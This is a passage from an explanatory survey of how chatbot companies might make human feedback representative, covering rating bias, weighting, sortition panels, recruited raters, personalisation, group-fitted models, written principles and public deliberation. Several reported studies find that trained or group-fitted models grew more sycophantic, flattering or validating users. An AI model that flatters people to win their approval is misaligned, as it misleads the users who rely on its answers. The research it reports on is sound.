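Weighting makes the result less precise. By a standard approximation, these 1,000 weighted votes are only as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. If only 20 hobbyists had voted, their votes would together count as 500, and all 820 votes would be only as informative as about 78 equally weighted ones.

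Neither method works if dissatisfied hobbyists vote more often than satisfied ones, because the ratings are then missing not at random within the group. Morandi and Viswanathan, the Cisco researchers who simulated this problem, also tested a correction. They sorted answers into 18 topics and used a statistical model to estimate, for each topic, how good the answers were and how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users were to rate them. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true share of good answers, in percentage points.

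| How much likelier dissatisfied users were to rate | Plain average | Inverse-probability weighting by topic | Model with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The model's estimate was always off by 4 to 13 points. Morandi and Viswanathan say in their abstract that the plain average was off by 25 to 43 points, but their results include errors as small as 2.5 points. When satisfaction didn't affect who left a rating, the correction made the estimate worse.

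The model needed this prior knowledge because the same thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs could come from a good chatbot or a mediocre one, as in the earlier example with 900 ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan built in the assumption that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied ones about 2.5 times as often, with some room for error. At the tenfold setting, four versions without this information were off by 22 to 33 points.

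Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can use its own feedback statistics to estimate how much more likely dissatisfied users are to rate than satisfied ones. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up, 10% get a thumbs-down, and about half are good, dissatisfied users must be about twice as likely to rate. But this calculation requires a guess about the share of good answers, which is what the company wants to find out. They consider the guess harmless because the true share should lie between 30% and 70%. Yet the real chatbot they mention had an estimated share of 83%. At that level, the same feedback rates would mean that dissatisfied users were almost ten times as likely to rate.

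The corrected estimates were also imprecise. At the tenfold setting, the model estimated that between 38% and 72% of answers were good, when the true share was 62%. In 50 repeats, its range always contained the truth but was typically 40 points wide, so it could hardly distinguish a mediocre chatbot from a good one. The researchers also left out about half of the answers because they didn't fit any topic. A company could check such a correction by having people judge a small random sample of conversations, which would probably be more useful than refining the model.

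This method estimates how good a chatbot's answers are, but it doesn't train a model. A company can also use weights in training by making some comparisons count more in the loss.

Weights can't remove a taste that every group of raters shares. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, deal with this by giving each rater a bias towards a chosen feature, such as length:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + θ_k × (g_A − g_B))))

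Here d is the gap in quality between the answers, g is 1 if an answer has the feature, such as being long, and 0 if not, and θ_k is how strongly rater k favours it. The votes show whether one rater favours long answers more than another. But if every θ_k rises by 1 and the value of length falls by 1, the formula predicts the same votes, so no number of votes can show whether long answers are better or everyone is biased towards them.

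The company has to decide for itself how often the model should give long answers. It could, for example, keep the rate from before training. With that rate, the method removed about half of the extra length caused by ordinary DPO training on real raters' judgements. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of rate a normative decision, and the choice of target population is one too.

### Drawing a panel from the raters

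A company can also pick a balanced panel from the people who have already given feedback. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried this with PRISM, whose participants had reported their backgrounds. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as some citizens' assemblies do. They drew only from panels that met quotas roughly matching US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They designed the lottery so that the person least likely to be picked had the highest chance the quotas allowed. The largest panel that met the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 raters.

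The researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the panel's judgements alone. They trained a second on everyone's judgements, weighting each person by their chance of getting onto a panel, so someone with a 30% chance counted three times as much as someone with a 10% chance. For both copies, they first averaged each person's comparisons so that people who had made many had no extra influence. They trained a third copy on all comparisons, weighted equally.

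GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles from an earlier public consultation in the United States.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Win rate against the model trained on all comparisons equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% |
| The panel only | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% |

The panel's model also beat one trained on PRISM's own US sample, with a win rate of 57.6%. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the values of a representative public.

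The weighted model's 52% is probably the better guide to how much balance helps. Sana and colleagues prove that its training objective equals the panel's objective averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. If balance alone explained the panel's 61.8%, the weighted model should have done about as well. The researchers drew only one panel, so they may have been lucky. Both models also trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went through its smaller set of comparisons about 20 times and the weighted model went through its set twice. When the researchers shortened the panel's training, the ranking of the models stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly.

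Only 56 of the panel's 145 members had taken part from the United States, because PRISM had too few US raters to fill the quotas. A language model did all the judging, and nobody asked members of the public which model they preferred.

This kind of balancing would reduce users' privacy, because a chatbot company would have to know the religion, ethnicity and marital status of everyone who rates a response, and keep those details linked to their ratings. Anthropic, by contrast, currently separates ratings from user IDs before using them. Sana and colleagues warn of misuse, recommend strong governance and acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Since age, gender and race predict little about a person's ratings, a company could collect a lot of sensitive data for a small correction. Weighting by how often people chat or rate responses may work better, and the company already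 has those records.

### Recruiting people instead of waiting for them

Recruiting raters avoids some of this problem, because people can agree to share their details for a study, and the company doesn't have to attach such details to everyone's chats. PRISM worked this way, and later projects have been much larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, that the dataset contains 233,000 comparisons in several languages from representative samples in five countries.

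Balanced recruitment isn't enough if raters have too little to choose from. The Community Alignment researchers designed their data collection around evidence that models can't learn certain preferences from data collected in existing ways. A rater who would like a religious perspective on grief can't show it by choosing between two secular answers. The researchers don't recommend that models satisfy every preference they can learn, and mention personalisation within limits as one alternative.

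To review the rules in its Model Spec, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries for its *Collective alignment* project. About a third lived in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could compare its rankings with the participants'.

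On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI points out that the reasoning model had been trained on data about human preferences. That training, rather than a match between the written rules and participants' views, may explain part of the agreement.

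Participants also had to be able to read English, which probably excluded many ChatGPT users. They judged each answer on its own, without considering wider effects. For instance, someone might approve of an erotic story without thinking about whether children could get one too.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec in two ways. A reasoning model looked for patterns, wrote proposals and tested whether they brought the ranking closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach missed, but one researcher couldn't read the responses of a million people.

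OpenAI staff then decided which proposals to adopt, postpone or reject. They had some good reasons not to simply follow the participants, since a permissive rule that looks fine in one conversation could enable mass manipulation. But OpenAI did not check with the participants that its proposals reflected what they meant.

### Fitting the model to each person or group

If a chatbot could give each user what they prefer, nobody would need to agree on a default. Kirk and colleagues tested this in September 2025 by inviting PRISM's participants back two years after they rated the original chatbots. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which.

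One chatbot was an ordinary Llama model, and another was a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers had trained a third on everyone's PRISM ratings. The fourth learned from the same ratings, but also learned a set of numbers representing each participant's tastes. The table shows how often people picked each chatbot's opening answer as the best, and how they rated the whole conversation from 0 to 100.

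| Chatbot | Picked first | Rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |

The personal code added only about 1.5 points on top of what the model gained from everyone's ratings. So a varied group of raters can improve a shared model for most people even though the raters disagree. The personal code might do better with more data, since each participant had supplied only about five conversations in 2023. The result for putting descriptions in the prompt may not apply to the best current chatbots, because the researchers used small open models and simple prompts. Almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, and those who did may be keener on chatbots than those who didn't.

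Both trained models flattered people more, with answers scoring on average half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Participants also gave better ratings to more sycophantic conversations. Personalisation changes whose approval a model learns from, but approval can still be a poor measure of what helps the person.

Participants gave an average acceptability rating of 74 out of 100 to personalisation methods that ask people directly, such as ratings or written preferences. Methods that infer preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits averaged 52.5. Asking people directly also requires less guesswork from the company.

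A cheaper idea is to have a language model play the people who don't give feedback, but simulated users like those Kirk and colleagues tested couldn't replace real ones. The researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's background and self-described values, then had it talk to the same four chatbots. GPT-4o ranked the chatbots in the right order overall, but it identified a participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. It was also more than six times as likely to rank a chatbot first if that chatbot was listed first.

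Companies could also fit a separate model to each group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* for 13 groups of Americans defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They trained four small models to argue for each group's most common answers to opinion polls. On questions where groups disagreed, DPO training raised the share of answers that matched the group the model was trained for from 29% to 41%.

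Some groups gained more than others from the same amount of training. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled the gap. Women gained about three times as much as men and overtook them. Giving every group the same amount of training may therefore still serve some groups better than others.

The training also changed how the models treated users, though none of the test questions mentioned anyone's group. One test used Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Models trained on Democrats' answers tended to validate these posters more than before, and models trained on Republicans' answers validated them less. Yet the models trained on Democrats' answers also accepted the poster's account less readily. In a separate test, they were less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user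 challenged it.

Fitting a model to a group raised some measures of sycophancy and lowered others, so an average of all seven would have hidden much of the change. Zhao and colleagues caution that some of the change may reflect different moral views rather than more sycophancy. They also trained each version only once, so a second run might give somewhat different results.

A group's most common answer can also misrepresent many of its members. If 40% of a group choose one answer and 35% choose another, the model learns to argue for the first and against the second. Learning from individuals avoids this problem but needs more data from each person.

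### Replacing votes with written principles

A company can avoid relying on raters by writing down how the model should behave. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. Another model then picks the answer in each pair that better follows the principles, and those choices train a reward model. It matters less who clicks thumbs up or down, because the choices no longer come from users.

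Who writes the principles matters more. Conitzer and colleagues note that the method's developers called their own first list fairly ad hoc. In 2023, Anthropic and CIP invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The group roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and region. Participants could vote on proposed rules or add their own.

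Sana and colleagues report that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which produced the list of 75 principles later used to test the sortition panel. Each participant cast about 38 votes on average, which would cover only 3% of the statements. Even so, participants voted on general rules that apply to every conversation, while a thumbs-up rates only one. They could also support a rule for situations they had never faced, such as how the chatbot should treat someone in crisis.

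Principles may also carry over to situations that no rater has seen. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's test score but not its results in separate audits.

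This is good evidence that a model can learn more from reasons than from a set of similar examples. But the test measured serious misbehaviour, which nearly everyone opposes, so it doesn't show whether written reasons can settle how blunt a chatbot should be. The right default for bluntness depends on whom the company wants to please.

Written principles also leave a lot to interpretation. OpenAI's example is a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could justify several rankings of the same answers. If a model trained on users' ratings interprets the principles, the raters' tastes can influence the rankings again. A company would have to check the model's interpretation against examples and decide whose reading of those examples to use.

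### Public discussion in place of more ratings

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that a larger and more varied group of raters would not solve the main problem. Ratings let people comment on what a chatbot says but not on what it is for. A teacher can give a thumbs-down to a finished essay that ChatGPT wrote for a pupil, but she can't use the button to ask whether it should write pupils' essays at all.

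The researchers want companies to hold a continuing dialogue with the public about the purpose and uses of language models. They say groups and institutions that represent the people most affected should take part, and suggest starting with workshops in education, healthcare and journalism. They mention earlier steps, including Meta's Community Forums on rules for generative AI and Google's discussions with historically under-represented groups in the United States.

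They also criticise most of these experiments for assuming that people can and should reach a consensus. A company has a commercial interest in agreement, so it may prefer a process that plays down objections. Participants usually discuss how a finished model should answer and have no say in earlier decisions, such as whether to build it. The same criticism applies to the public constitution and to OpenAI's later consultation.

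Discussion is slow and expensive, and Cooper and Zafiroglu admit that turning its results into instructions for developers is difficult. It also has its own selection effects, because people with strong views and free evenings are more likely to attend unless the organisers choose participants by lottery and pay them. A group of teachers might settle whether a chatbot should write essays for pupils, but it couldn't decide the length and tone of thousands of kinds of answer, so companies would still need ratings for those.
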